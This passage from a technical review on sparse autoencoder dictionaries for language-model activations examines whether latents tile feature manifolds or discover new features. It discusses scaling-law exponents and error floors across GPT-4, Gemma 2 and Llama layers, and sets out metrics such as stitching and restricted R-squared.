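Olah's account is the main rival to tiling as an explanation of why a dictionary with millions of latents has none for some things the model can clearly answer questions about. It holds that the latents are well used but too few. The two explanations are compatible, and Michaud and colleagues worry that tiling would make the shortage worse. Olah's argument does not depend on a count of latents, which tiling could inflate. Its weak point is that it infers a model's features from the questions the model can answer. A model that can answer a question about a street corner need not have a separate sparse feature for that corner. It could combine features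 for the two streets, just as the two broader latents together identify New York City.

A hundred times 13 million is 1.3 billion, far more than the number of entries in any activation vector. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, examine whether a layer has room for so many. They assume that each feature has a direction, that at most $k$ of $m$ features are present at once, and that a linear probe must read each feature's value to within a fixed error. They prove that a layer needs no more than the order of $k^2 \log m$ neurons, and at least the order of

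$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

The number of features $m$ can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The number of neurons required grows much faster with $k$, the number of features present together, than with $m$. Doubling $k$ requires about four times as many neurons for the same $m$. The guarantee also covers every possible combination of $k$ features, including those with the worst interference, while a network only has to handle the combinations that occur in its data.

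The constants in these bounds depend on the permitted error, so the bounds do not give a number for a particular model. They also describe capacity, and a layer with room for a billion features may contain only a million. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total, and doubted whether finding "all the features" was the right goal.

### One threshold, two explanations

The concept test looks like direct evidence about discovery, because it shows how rare a concept can be and still get a latent. The allocation model predicts how this limit should move as the dictionary grows. Let $i_c$ be the rank of the rarest feature with a latent. Its frequency is proportional to $i_c^{-(1+\alpha)}$. In the discovery regime $i_c$ grows in proportion to $N$, and in the accumulation regime it grows as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. Substituting gives

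$$p_{i_c} \propto N^{-(1+\alpha)} \quad (\alpha < \beta), \qquad p_{i_c} \propto N^{-(1+\beta)} \quad (\beta < \alpha)$$

The results look alike because the frequency threshold follows the slope of the loss curve in both regimes. At the optimum, the last latent on every feature lowers the loss by the same amount μ, and the rarest feature found is just common enough for a latent to lower the loss by that much. Its frequency is therefore proportional to μ, which is also the amount by which adding one latent to the dictionary lowers the loss, $-d\mathcal{L}/dN$. If the loss above its floor falls as $N^{-w}$, the threshold falls as $N^{-(1+w)}$. The concept test thus measures the width exponent again, and like the loss curve it can determine only the smaller of α and β.

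A threshold proportional to $1/N$ means that $w$ is close to zero. Then either α is close to zero and features are roughly Zipf-distributed, or β is close to zero and the loss on a manifold falls very slowly as latents are added. Templeton and colleagues suggested a connection to Zipf's law, under which the millionth feature would be ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth.

The curves do not determine the exponent precisely. If the threshold fell as $N^{-1.5}$, the rescaled curves of the smallest and largest dictionaries would lie a factor of 3.4 apart, which would be hard to miss. If it fell as $N^{-1.2}$, they would lie only a factor of 1.6 apart, which could pass for overlap on a logarithmic axis.

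The table works out one discrete case and one tiling case for the live latents in the three dictionaries. In the discrete case, α is zero, each feature takes one latent, and the most common feature is present on 90 per cent of tokens. In the tiling case, α is 0.5, every feature has a β of 0.05, and the most common feature is present on 60 per cent of tokens. These percentages set the height of each curve. The calculation omits the small correction for the first latent on a manifold.

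| Live latents | Discrete: threshold × live latents | Discrete: features found | Tiling: threshold × live latents | Tiling: features found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 million | 0.90 | 1.03 million | 0.93 | 7,600 |
| 2.73 million | 0.90 | 2.73 million | 0.89 | 15,000 |
| 11.7 million | 0.90 | 11.7 million | 0.83 | 42,000 |

In both cases the threshold is slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, as in the concept test. The number of features found differs by a factor of 280 in the largest dictionary.

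The figure of 42,000 is unrealistic because it treats every feature, even one for a chemical element, as a slowly tiled manifold. But in a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, with α at 0.5 and β far below it, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, even though just one feature was such a manifold and the rest were discrete.

Estimating α from the concepts themselves could distinguish the cases. Latent firing rates are unsuitable for this because tiling flattens their ranking. If a dictionary has latents for most concepts above its threshold, the number of distinct concepts above the threshold is roughly $D(N)$. For the largest dictionary, the test would be to count the concepts that occur more often than about once in 12 million tokens and see whether the total is closer to ten million or ten thousand. The four categories in the concept test contain at most 800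 concepts, far too few for this. Lists of words, people and places could extend the count, but they would omit abstract features such as sarcasm or code errors, which have no fixed name to search for.

Another possible explanation involves neither regime. Templeton and colleagues suggest that a concept may need to appear some fixed number of times in training before a dictionary learns a latent for it. The threshold would then depend on the number of training tokens. If larger dictionaries were trained on proportionally more tokens, the training schedule alone could produce a threshold of $1/N$.

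### Sorting the latents of a larger dictionary

Another approach is to compare two dictionaries directly and check which latents in the larger one represent something new. The dictionaries trained on Claude contain clear examples of latents that do and latents that don't. One San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake latents near the San Francisco ones, and nothing in the smallest dictionary resembles this group.

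Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask introduced a method called stitching in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024) to measure what a larger dictionary adds to a smaller one. They add a latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one and check the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues developed the method further in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small with 768 to 98,304 latents and two from Gemma Scope.

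Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they use a shortcut. A latent counts as novel if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary, and otherwise as a reconstruction latent. (For Gemma Scope they set the limit at 0.4.) Between the GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents, the results were as follows:

| | Novel latents | Reconstruction latents |
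|---|---|---|
| Error falls when added | 628 | 281 |
| Error rises when added | 29 | 598 |
| Total | 657 | 879 |

The larger dictionary has 657 novel latents, 43 per cent of its total. Adding them all to the smaller dictionary lowers its error by almost 10 per cent. The shortcut disagrees with the direct test for about a fifth of the latents, mostly ones that it classes as reconstruction latents but that do lower the error. The original post gives a general figure for larger dictionaries of 35 per cent novel and 65 per cent reconstruction latents. Some of the novelty comes from variation between training runs, since about 6 per cent of latents have no counterpart even between dictionaries of the same size.

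The allocation model predicts that if every feature is discrete, half of the larger dictionary's latents will represent new features when the width doubles. If α is 0.5 and every feature has a β of 0.05, it predicts that only about 3 per cent of 1,536 latents will represent features that the 768-latent dictionary lacked, and that this share will shrink with every further doubling. The observed share of 43 per cent is much closer to the discrete case.

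However, a new tile on an old manifold can also be counted as novel. Suppose the activation is a unit vector and the nearest latent in the smaller dictionary points an angle $\theta$ away from it. Alone, this latent leaves a squared error of at least $\sin^2\theta$. If we add a tile that points straight at the activation and fires with strength 1, the reconstruction overshoots by the old latent's contribution, and the squared error becomes $\cos^2\theta$. The new tile therefore lowers the error if $\theta$ exceeds 45 degrees, that is, if the cosine similarity is below 0.71. This is almost exactly the threshold that Bussmann and Leask chose, mainly because it was about where latents changed from lowering the error to raising it.

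A handful of latents can cover a circle at 45-degree spacing, but covering the six-dimensional surface of a sphere at that spacing takes several hundred. Until such a manifold has that many latents, stitching will tend to classify its new tiles as new information, even though $D(N)$ has not changed. High-dimensional manifolds are also where the allocation model predicts latents will accumulate.

The reconstruction latents are no better as a measure of tiling. Some are near copies of old latents, some are narrower versions of a discrete concept, and others combine several concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of a small dictionary with three latents for colours and three for shapes. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so one active latent replaces two. They found that some latents in a larger dictionary closely resemble several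 latents in a smaller one, as this example predicts.

To find out how common such combinations are, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It describes each direction with about four of its own 2,304 latents. The latent for Einstein, for example, breaks down into latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few others. These descriptions account for 55 per cent of the variance of the decoder directions, so many latents are at least partly combinations of simpler ones.

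The original post also effectively contains a rough growth curve for $D(N)$. Bussmann and Leask built a combined dictionary by starting with the smallest dictionary and adding only the novel latents from each larger one. The combined dictionary had 1,425 latents after they added from the dictionary with 1,536, and 40,214 after they added from the one with 49,152. It grew 28-fold while the width grew 32-fold, which gives an exponent of about 0.96. If $D$ grew as $N^{0.7}$, the combined dictionary would have grown only 11-fold.

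The exponent of 0.96 probably overstates the growth. At 10,485 latents, the combined dictionary has about 110 active latents per token, against 44 in an ordinary dictionary of 12,288. Some of the difference arises because the method leaves out the latents that would make the code sparser. But Bussmann and Leask also found that the combined dictionary reconstructs worse after several additions unless they retrain the decoder, because the "novel" latents still share directions and overshoot together. The method can also undercount new features, because it classes a new feature within 45 degrees of a related one as a reconstruction latent. The exponent is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit, though true growth as slow as $N^{0.7}$ in these small GPT-2 dictionaries would be surprising.

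### Extrapolating from one feature per latent

With an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.05, as in the tiling case above, $D$ grows as $N^{0.7}$. Suppose an analyst finds that each of the 10,000 live latents in a dictionary corresponds to a separate feature, and assumes that this will hold at larger widths, when the slower growth applies from there on.

| Live latents | Features the analyst expects | Features found |
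|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 251,000 |
| 10 million | 10 million | 1.26 million |

At ten million latents, the analyst overestimates the number of features by a factor of eight, and this factor doubles with each further tenfold increase in width. The error is larger when the analyst plans a dictionary to find ten million features. Since $N$ grows as $D^{1/0.7}$, that dictionary needs about 193 million live latents instead of ten million.

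Olah's estimate changes in the same way. If each latent represented one feature, finding a hundred times as many features would take a hundred times as many latents, or 1.3 billion instead of 13 million. If $D$ grew as $N^{0.7}$, it would take 720 times as many latents, or about 9.4 billion.

In the discovery regime the mistake is milder, because the ratio of features to latents settles at a constant, which is one feature for every twelve latents when α is 0.1 and β is 0.2. An analyst who counts every latent as a feature then overstates the number of features twelvefold at every large width, but correctly predicts that a dictionary ten times wider yields ten times as many features.

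Tiling affects the rule that Templeton and colleagues drew from their threshold much less than it affects the feature count. In the discrete case from the earlier table, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens gets a latent when the dictionary has about 900 million live latents, compared with about 670 million in the tiling case. The rule therefore gives nearly the right width for including a particular rare concept under both assumptions. But at those widths, the discrete dictionary represents 900 million features and the tiling dictionary about 710,000.

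## Scaling curves across layers, models and training budgets

How much a count of latents misleads depends on α and β, but scaling studies measure the slope of a loss curve, not α or β directly. Published results are consistent with width exponents from 0.05 to 0.49, and both extremes come from the same layer of the same model. The exponent depends on how researchers treat the loss floor, how many latents they let fire, and how long they train.

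### A law for one layer of GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They wanted a late layer, which should contain many features, but not one so late that it mostly serves the next-token prediction. They trained each dictionary to convergence and divided its squared error by the error of always predicting the average activation. A loss of 0.3 therefore means that 30 per cent of the variance is missing. Their fitted law, for width $N$ and $k$ active latents, is

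$$L(N,k) = A(k)\,N^{-w(k)} + B(k)$$

with

$$A(k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k}, \qquad w(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 \ln k, \qquad B(k) = e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

The first term is the error that adding latents can remove. $A(k)$ sets its size and $w(k)$ is the width exponent. $B(k)$ is the error floor, which falls slowly as $k$, the number of latents allowed to be active, increases. The law holds only for small $k$, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of entries in the activation vector.

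At $k = 50$ the exponent is 0.181 and the floor is 0.19. The law then gives these losses:

| Latents | Removable part | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.289 | 0.192 | 0.480 |
| 131,072 | 0.198 | 0.192 | 0.390 |

Because the exponent is so small, halving the removable part takes about 46 times as many latents. The floor already makes up half of the total at around 157,000 latents. Fitting a straight line to the two totals without a floor would give a slope of 0.10 instead of 0.181.

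The exponent also grows with $k$, from 0.16 at 32 active latents to 0.25 at 256. This doesn't fit well with the view that the slope equals α, because feature frequencies don't depend on $k$. It fits β better, since several neighbouring latents can cover a manifold more accurately than one. But competition among TopK latents could have the same effect, because a latent for a rare feature lowers the loss less if other latents often keep it out of the top $k$. The dependence on $k$ is weak evidence for tiling and a reason not to read $w$ as a pure measure of feature frequencies.

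### What lies behind the floor

Gao and colleagues had not expected to need a floor, since a large enough dictionary can reconstruct anything. They tentatively suggest that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, ranging down to pure noise. To see how noise behaves, they trained dictionaries with 32 active latents on random Gaussian vectors with 768 entries. The loss fell with an exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for activations of GPT-2 small, which have about as many entries. A tenfold wider dictionary removes 45 per cent of the error on GPT-2 small but only 9 per cent of the error on noise, so the error on noise looks almost constant over the widths that are practical to train.

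In the terms of the allocation model, this is a component present on every input whose loss falls extremely slowly as it gets more latents. Latents should accumulate on exactly such a component. A rough calculation shows how many. Suppose noise makes up a fifth of the variance and its loss falls as $m^{-0.04}$ when $m$ latents serve it. At the optimum, the last of these latents lowers the loss by as much as the last latent in the whole dictionary does:

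$$0.04 \times 0.2 \times m^{-1.04} = w\,A\,N^{-(1+w)}$$

With the GPT-4 values at $k = 50$, noise would take about 1,900 of 16,384 latents (11 per cent) and about 19,700 of 131,072 (15 per cent), and its share would keep rising with dictionary size. The calculation is crude, because the exponent of 0.04 comes from dictionaries that used all 32 active latents on noise, while a real dictionary has to divide them between noise and everything else. Still, it suggests that subtracting a floor could hide the component on which latents accumulate and leave a healthy-looking exponent for the rest.

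Another result suggests that part of the error hardly shrinks. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) splits the error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a nonlinear remainder. According to Zaher and colleagues' summary, the remainder at middle layers of Google's Gemma 2 models stays roughly constant as the width grows tenfold. A component with an exponent of 0.04 would shrink by only 9 per cent over that range, so the result is consistent with either a true floor or a very slow decline.

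The size of the floor is also uncertain, and every estimate of it extrapolates to a dictionary that nobody has trained. Gao and colleagues also fitted the GPT-4 loss against computing budget, without training to convergence, and got a floor of 0.09. The joint law gives 0.20 for 32 active latents and 0.16 for 512.

### Sixty-eight layers of Gemma 2

The GPT-4 law describes a single layer. Zaher and colleagues asked whether the exponent is the same at other depths, using 312 Gemma Scope dictionaries for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 532 for the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. At each layer they fitted the law without a floor,

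$$\ln L = a_0 + b_N \ln N + b_k \ln k + g \ln N \ln k$$

and read off the exponent at 50 active latents, $w = -(b_N + g \ln 50)$.

The exponent varies a lot with depth. It is high at the input, falls to a low point in the middle layers, climbs to a peak about five-sixths of the way through the network, and is low again in the final layers. Reconstruction error is highest around the middle.

To explain this pattern, they describe each layer by four numbers, estimated using activations from different documents than those used to measure the error. They estimate intrinsic dimension by comparing each activation's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which are almost equal when the data vary in many directions. For curvature, they find the main directions of variation among an activation's 30 nearest neighbours and among its 200 nearest, and record how much more variance lies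 outside those directions in the larger group. Tangent variation measures how far the main directions rotate between neighbouring activations, and heterogeneity measures how much the dimension varies within a neighbourhood.

The next table shows how well each number predicts a layer's exponent when the fit leaves that layer out. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

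| Predictor | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Curvature | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Tangent variation | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Heterogeneity | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.81 |

Curvature alone does better than all four together, and the relation carries over between the models. A fit on the 2B layers predicts the 9B exponents with a score of 0.92, and a fit on the 9B layers predicts the 2B exponents with a score of 0.97.

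However, these scores make any smooth predictor look better than it is, because the exponents of adjacent layers are highly correlated (0.96 in the smaller model and 0.99 in the larger one). The 68 layers therefore amount to far fewer independent observations. For a harder test, Zaher and colleagues split each model into four blocks of consecutive layers, removed one block together with the layer on either side of it, and predicted the block from the rest. They compared the results with those of curves that depend only on depth.

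| Predictor | 2B, fitted layers | 2B, held-out blocks | 9B, fitted layers | 9B, held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic curve in depth | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Spline in depth | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The depth curves fit best but are the worst at predicting the missing layers, with scores below zero, which means that guessing the average would have done better. Geometry keeps most of its predictive power, which rules out the explanation that curvature is merely a stand-in for depth. But the test favors geometry, because a depth curve has to extrapolate into the missing block while geometry is measured at the missing layers themselves. A fairer comparison would include another property measured at each layer, such as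 how evenly the variance spreads over the principal components, but this one doesn't. Neither geometry nor a spline in depth predicts the variation that the other leaves unexplained.

### What curvature predicts

Most of the relation between curvature and the exponent seems to come from the floor. Three layers in each model have dictionaries of more than two widths, up to a million latents, which is enough to fit a floor. In the 2B model, the exponent $w$ fitted with a floor is almost the same at all three layers, between 0.38 and 0.40. Without a floor, the exponent falls from 0.23 at the least curved layer to 0.12 at the most curved. When a floor $B$ sits under a removable part $R$, the measured slope is roughly $w\,R/(R+B)$, so these numbers imply that the floor makes up about 40 per cent of the error at the least curved layer and 70 per cent at the most curved. Curvature therefore mainly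 predicts how much of a layer's error is floor, as Zaher and colleagues also say. This agrees with their results on synthetic manifolds, where curvature mainly affected the remaining error and dimension mainly affected the rate.

The fitted floors also rise with curvature and with dimension in both models. But the comparison covers only three layers per model, and a random ordering would match in both models one time in 36. The researchers call this evidence suggestive.

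The form of the floor is also uncertain. They compared a constant floor with three alternatives, including a second, slower power law. A criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured the constant at five of the six layers. But an error with an exponent of 0.04 would fall by only 15 per cent between 16,384 and a million latents, and such a criterion tends to favour a constant over so slight a trend. They also dropped 19 of 212 points before fitting. At nine of these, a wider dictionary had a higher loss, which no version of the law allows. At the other ten, the local slope was implausible or grew steeper with width. Most of the 19 were at the two largest widths, which reveal the most about the floor.

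The other 62 layers have only two common widths, 16K and 65K latents for the 2B model and 16K and 128K for the 9B model. For most layers, the exponent is therefore the slope between two points, which are too few to show whether the curve bends. A floor of unknown size also lowers these exponents.

### The shape of a layer and the shape of a feature

The allocation model depends on the shape of individual features, but Zaher and colleagues measured the shape of a layer's whole cloud of activations, in which each point is a sum of many features. The two shapes can be completely different.

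Suppose that every feature in a layer is a straight direction with a varying strength, so that no feature manifolds exist and the dictionary is in the discovery regime. A token with 20 features present can still vary in 20 ways, which gives the layer a local dimension of about 20. That would fit the estimates of about 15 to 26 for the six layers with floors. Such a layer can also have a positive curvature estimate, even though its features are straight. The 30 nearest neighbours of an activation may share its features, but some of the 200 nearest will have other features, whose directions lie outside the first 20. As the neighbourhood grows, more of the variance lies outside those 20 directions, and the estimator counts this as curvature.

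The number of neighbours has a similar effect. Thirty neighbours can spread over at most 30 directions, so about 20 directions capture most of their variance whatever shape they form. Two hundred neighbours can spread over 200 directions, so if the activations contain noise in many dimensions, the same 20 directions capture a smaller share of the variance, even in a flat region. The curvature estimate may therefore respond to the noise that Gao's group blamed for the floor. Zaher and colleagues present curvature as an addition to that explanation, and their synthetic experiment supports this because they set the curvature directly. Curvature and noise are harder to separate in the real layers.

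The opposite error is also possible. A manifold for dates might have six dimensions and take up thousands of latents, yet occur on only one token in 500, so it would hardly change an average over 50,000 activations from all kinds of text.

The Gemma 2 result is compatible with both regimes. If β is below α, layers whose features have more dimensions should have flatter curves. If α is below β, the slope depends on how quickly features become rare, which may well vary along with the layer's geometry, for instance if middle layers combine more features on each token. The slope gives only the smaller of the two exponents, and we can't tell which one that is just by finding a good predictor of the slope.

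### Training budgets

Wider dictionaries need more data to approach the optimum that the allocation model assumes. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens to convergence grows roughly as $N^{0.65}$ for GPT-4 and $N^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small. They note that this sublinear growth can't continue forever, since the number of tokens per latent would shrink towards zero.

The Gemma Scope dictionaries received 4 billion tokens at widths up to 16K, 8 billion from 32K to 524K, and 16 billion at 1M. If 4 billion was just enough for the narrowest, the GPT-4 rule asks for more than most of the wider ones got:

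| Width | Tokens by the rule | Tokens received |
|---|---|---|
| 65K | 9.8 billion | 8 billion |
| 128K | 15.5 billion | 8 billion |
| 1M | about 60 billion | 16 billion |

Undertraining raises the loss of the wide dictionaries, which flattens the curve. It should affect the 9B exponents, which depend on the 128K dictionaries, more than the 2B exponents. At the first two layers of the 9B model, the wider dictionary reconstructs worse than the narrow one at 50 active latents. Zaher and colleagues therefore treat their exponents as properties of the released dictionaries under this training schedule.

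Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) show in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* how large the effect can be. They trained 96 BatchTopK dictionaries with an average of 32 active latents on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, at four widths and three training budgets. They also varied how many of the activations were unique, from entirely fresh data to a small set repeated 128 times. The table gives the share of variance the best run left unexplained at the smallest and largest widths, and the slope between them.

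| Total tokens | 16K latents | 128K latents | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 0.361 | 0.327 | 0.05 |
| 640 million | 0.348 | 0.289 | 0.09 |
| 1.28 billion | 0.347 | 0.280 | 0.10 |

Training on ten times more data barely improves the narrow dictionary but doubles the slope of the scaling curve. Much of the flatness in the first row comes from undertraining, though a researcher who saw only that row might attribute it to accumulation. The results in the last row may not be final, because the 128K dictionary was still improving between the two larger budgets.

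Koriagin and colleagues also fitted a law with one penalty for limited width, one for limited data, and a ceiling on the variance explained. The fitted ceiling is 0.760, equivalent to an error floor of 0.24, and the width exponent is 0.49. Nearly all of the difference between this exponent and the slope of 0.10 for the same dictionaries comes from the floor, since subtracting 0.24 from the two errors in the last row raises the slope to 0.47. The best dictionary explained only 0.72 of the variance, so the ceiling is again an extrapolation. They trained each setting once and report no error bars.

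The variety of training activations matters as well as their number. With 128 million total tokens, the 16K dictionary explained 0.580 of the variance when trained repeatedly on 1 million different activations, and 0.639 when every activation was new. At the largest budget, the number of different activations needed to come within half a percentage point of the best score grew roughly in proportion to width, from 20 million at 16K to 160 million at 128K. This is faster than total tokens grow under the GPT-4 rule. Giving every width the same budget is therefore a poor way to make a scaling curve fair.

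Loss can also level off before the latents stop changing. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of autoencoder on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with versions trained on 500 million. At 25 and 50 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to that of the 500-million-token versions. They measured reconstruction by how much of the language model's predictive performance it preserves, relative to deleting the activations altogether. This test is lenient because deletion is so damaging that even poor autoencoders score well, as Gao's group had pointed out.

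They then paired the latents of each small-data dictionary one to one with those of the full run. For BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a close match rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million. Most latents still had no close match when reconstruction had almost stopped improving.

If latents tile, some of this mismatch would remain even with unlimited data. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge to the same latents, provided that the best dictionary is unique apart from the order of its latents. A tiled sphere breaks that condition, because rotating all the tiles together leaves the loss unchanged. With fine tiling on a circle, the rotated tiles would still closely match the originals, but on a high-dimensional manifold even neighbouring tiles can be far apart. The paper also cites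 a finding that latents that differ between training runs cluster in subspaces that do reappear. Tiling would produce that pattern, but so would any other freedom to choose different directions within a subspace.

### When two exponents can be compared

Two models' scaling exponents could differ because of their feature frequencies or manifold dimensions, which are the differences of interest, or because of how the exponents were measured. Studies need to match in the number of active latents, the treatment of the floor, the range of widths, the training, the type of encoder, the error measure and the position in the network before it is worth discussing frequencies or dimensions as the cause.

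Zaher and colleagues make one such comparison, noting that the Gemma 2 exponents peak about five-sixths of the way through the network, the same relative depth as the GPT-4 layer, and come within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value of 0.181. They call this suggestive of a similarity between architectures. The table compares their observation with the list.

| Condition | Known effect on the exponent | Gemma 2 | GPT-4 |
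|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 0.16 at 32, 0.25 at 256 (GPT-4) | 50 on average | exactly 50 |
| Floor | 0.10 without, 0.49 with (Llama) | none | fitted |
| Widths | slope falls from 0.12 to 0.08 between 16K and 128K (Llama) | two | a longer series |
| Training | 0.05 to 0.10 as tokens grow tenfold (Llama) | fixed schedule, 4 to 8 billion tokens | to convergence |
| Encoder | steeper for TopK than for ReLU | JumpReLU | TopK |
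| Error measure | not known | error over squared length, extreme tokens dropped | error over that of predicting the average |
| Relative depth | 0.12 to 0.23 over three layers (Gemma 2 2B) | about 5/6 | 5/6 |

The Gemma 2 and GPT-4 measurements match only in depth and, nearly, in sparsity. The floor distorts the comparison most, because the Gemma 2 figure of about 0.15 is a slope without a floor, while the GPT-4 figure of 0.181 is an exponent with one. Without a floor, the GPT-4 law has a slope of 0.10 over the same widths. With floors, the Gemma 2 2B exponents are 0.38 to 0.40, though at layers about a fifth, a half and three-quarters of the way through the model. Either way, the Gemma 2 curves look steeper than the GPT-4 curve, and the two figures appear to agree only because they measure different quantities. Zaher and colleagues attribute the gap of 0.03 partly to the missing floor, but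 their fits at those other depths suggest that a floor would raise the Gemma 2 value far above 0.181. It is impossible to say whether the remaining difference reflects the models, the encoders or the training.

Gao and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by training dictionaries with 32 active latents on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. Larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and their curves were flatter. Most of the conditions in the table hold here, but several explanations are still possible. Larger models may represent more rare features, so that frequencies fall off more slowly and α is lower. Their features may vary in more ways, which would lower β. They may also have more features present on each token, so that 32 active latents cover a smaller part of the activation and leave a higher floor. Repeating the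 comparison at several values of $k$, with a floor fitted for each model, would test the last explanation but would not distinguish between the first two.

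## Judging a dictionary whose latents tile

Researchers also use loss to choose between dictionaries for the same layer, and normally prefer the one with the lower loss if both have the same width and number of active latents. When latents can tile features, the dictionary with the lower loss may represent fewer features.

### Lower loss with fewer features

Suppose a layer represents the time of day on one token in 100, as a point on a circle of radius 1. The layer also has sixteen rare features, each a single direction of strength 1 that is present on one token in 50,000. Two dictionaries differ only in how they use 24 latents. Dictionary A puts all 24 on the circle, while dictionary B puts eight there and one on each rare feature. In both, the circle's latents are active one at a time.

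| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents on the circle | 24 | 8 |
| Latents on rare features | 0 | 16 |
| Loss from the circle | 0.00006 | 0.00050 |
| Loss from the rare features | 0.00032 | 0 |
| Total | 0.00038 | 0.00050 |

A's loss is about a quarter lower than B's, although A has no latent for any of the sixteen rare features. The two are almost equally sparse, since B uses one more active latent on only one token in 3,125. Their losses would be equal if each rare feature occurred on about one token in 36,000. The best division of latents puts 15 on the circle, which still leaves seven rare features without a latent.

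The loss is working as designed here, because it weights each feature by its frequency and its squared length. Tests that swap the reconstruction into the language model and measure the model's predictions also favour common features, because they average over tokens. Someone searching for a rare concept needs a different weighting and would want B.

### What tiles are good for

Someone studying how the model represents time would want A because it locates the time more precisely. Each of its 24 latents covers about an hour, while each of B's eight covers three. A latent for "around three in the afternoon" is also easy to interpret.

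Bhalla and colleagues defend ordinary dictionaries on related grounds. If a dictionary reconstructs the activations well, its latents must preserve the activations' geometry, but they may not organise it usefully. They also compared the latents of differently designed dictionaries using optimal transport, which matches one set of points to another in the way that moves the points the least overall. The decoder directions matched poorly, but the dictionaries matched closely when the comparison was restricted to activations on a known manifold. Two dictionaries can therefore divide a manifold in different places and still give each input the same position on it.

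Tiling causes more problems when a single latent has to represent the whole feature. Bhalla and colleagues give the example of steering, where strengthening one tile pushes the activation off the manifold instead of along it. Tiling also makes it harder to label latents one at a time, because each label describes only a patch, and to match latents between training runs. They offer these explanations for problems that others had reported, and did not test each one separately.

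They regard dilution as worse than shattering because the overlapping latents of a diluted manifold have no clear individual roles, while each latent of a shattered manifold at least marks its own region.

### How much a few latents reconstruct

Stitching compares a dictionary with a smaller one. Restricted $R^2$ instead needs only one dictionary and a manifold whose points are known. Bhalla and colleagues compute it as follows:

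1. Encode the full activations, with all their features, and keep the inputs on which the manifold is present.
2. Pick the decoder direction that explains most of the manifold's variance, remove that direction from the data, and repeat until $n$ latents are chosen.
3. Set all other latents to zero and decode.
4. Compare the result $\hat m_j$ with the manifold's true contribution $m_j$ on each input $j$:

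$$R^2(n) = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \|m_j - \hat m_j\|^2}{\sum_j \|m_j - \bar m\|^2}$$

where $\bar m$ is the average contribution. A value near 1 when $n$ equals the dimension of the manifold's subspace means that a compact group of latents carries the whole shape.

On a circle tiled by 24 latents, any two of them reconstruct only a twelfth of the points, so $R^2(2)$ is about 0.08. The score detects tiling, but the four-latent basis solution, which reconstructs the circle perfectly, reaches only 0.5 because the north and east latents together cannot produce the southern or western parts of a point.

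Allowing four latents may not help, because once the procedure has chosen north and east, no variance remains in the plane and nothing favors choosing south and west next. For dictionaries with non-negative activations, the score can therefore stay low even when the number of latents allowed is well above the manifold's dimension and there is no tiling. This could account for part of the late plateau on Llama-3.1-8B, the main evidence there for dilution.

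Bhalla and colleagues use two further measures to map the regimes in their synthetic benchmark. The first is the support size, the number of latents that fire on at least 10 per cent of a manifold's points. It misses fine tilings altogether, since each of 24 tiles on a circle fires on only about 4 per cent of the points. The second is the spread of a latent's receptive field, which is the average distance between the points where it fires, divided by the average distance between points on the whole manifold. Spread is more useful for tiling because it is near 0 for a narrow tile and near 1 for a latent that fires everywhere.

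### Grouping latents by when they fire

In a language model nobody has a complete list of manifolds, so the groups have to come from the latents themselves. Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model from their synthetic benchmark again. They record each latent $i$ as $s_i = 1$ when it is active and $s_i = -1$ when it is not, and fit

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

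The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall, and $J_{ij}$ is the coupling between latents $i$ and $j$. If two latents are correlated only because both depend on a third, their coupling is zero. The method groups latents with strong positive or negative couplings, then checks that each group's activations vary mainly along a few directions.

The test on colours, days and temperature compared five measures. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one latent fires when another does) separated the concepts best, while decoder similarity and correlation between activation strengths failed to separate them. The test covered only nine latents, and its results rest on how the similarity matrices look. It gives no reason to prefer the Ising model to conditional co-activation, which is far simpler to compute.

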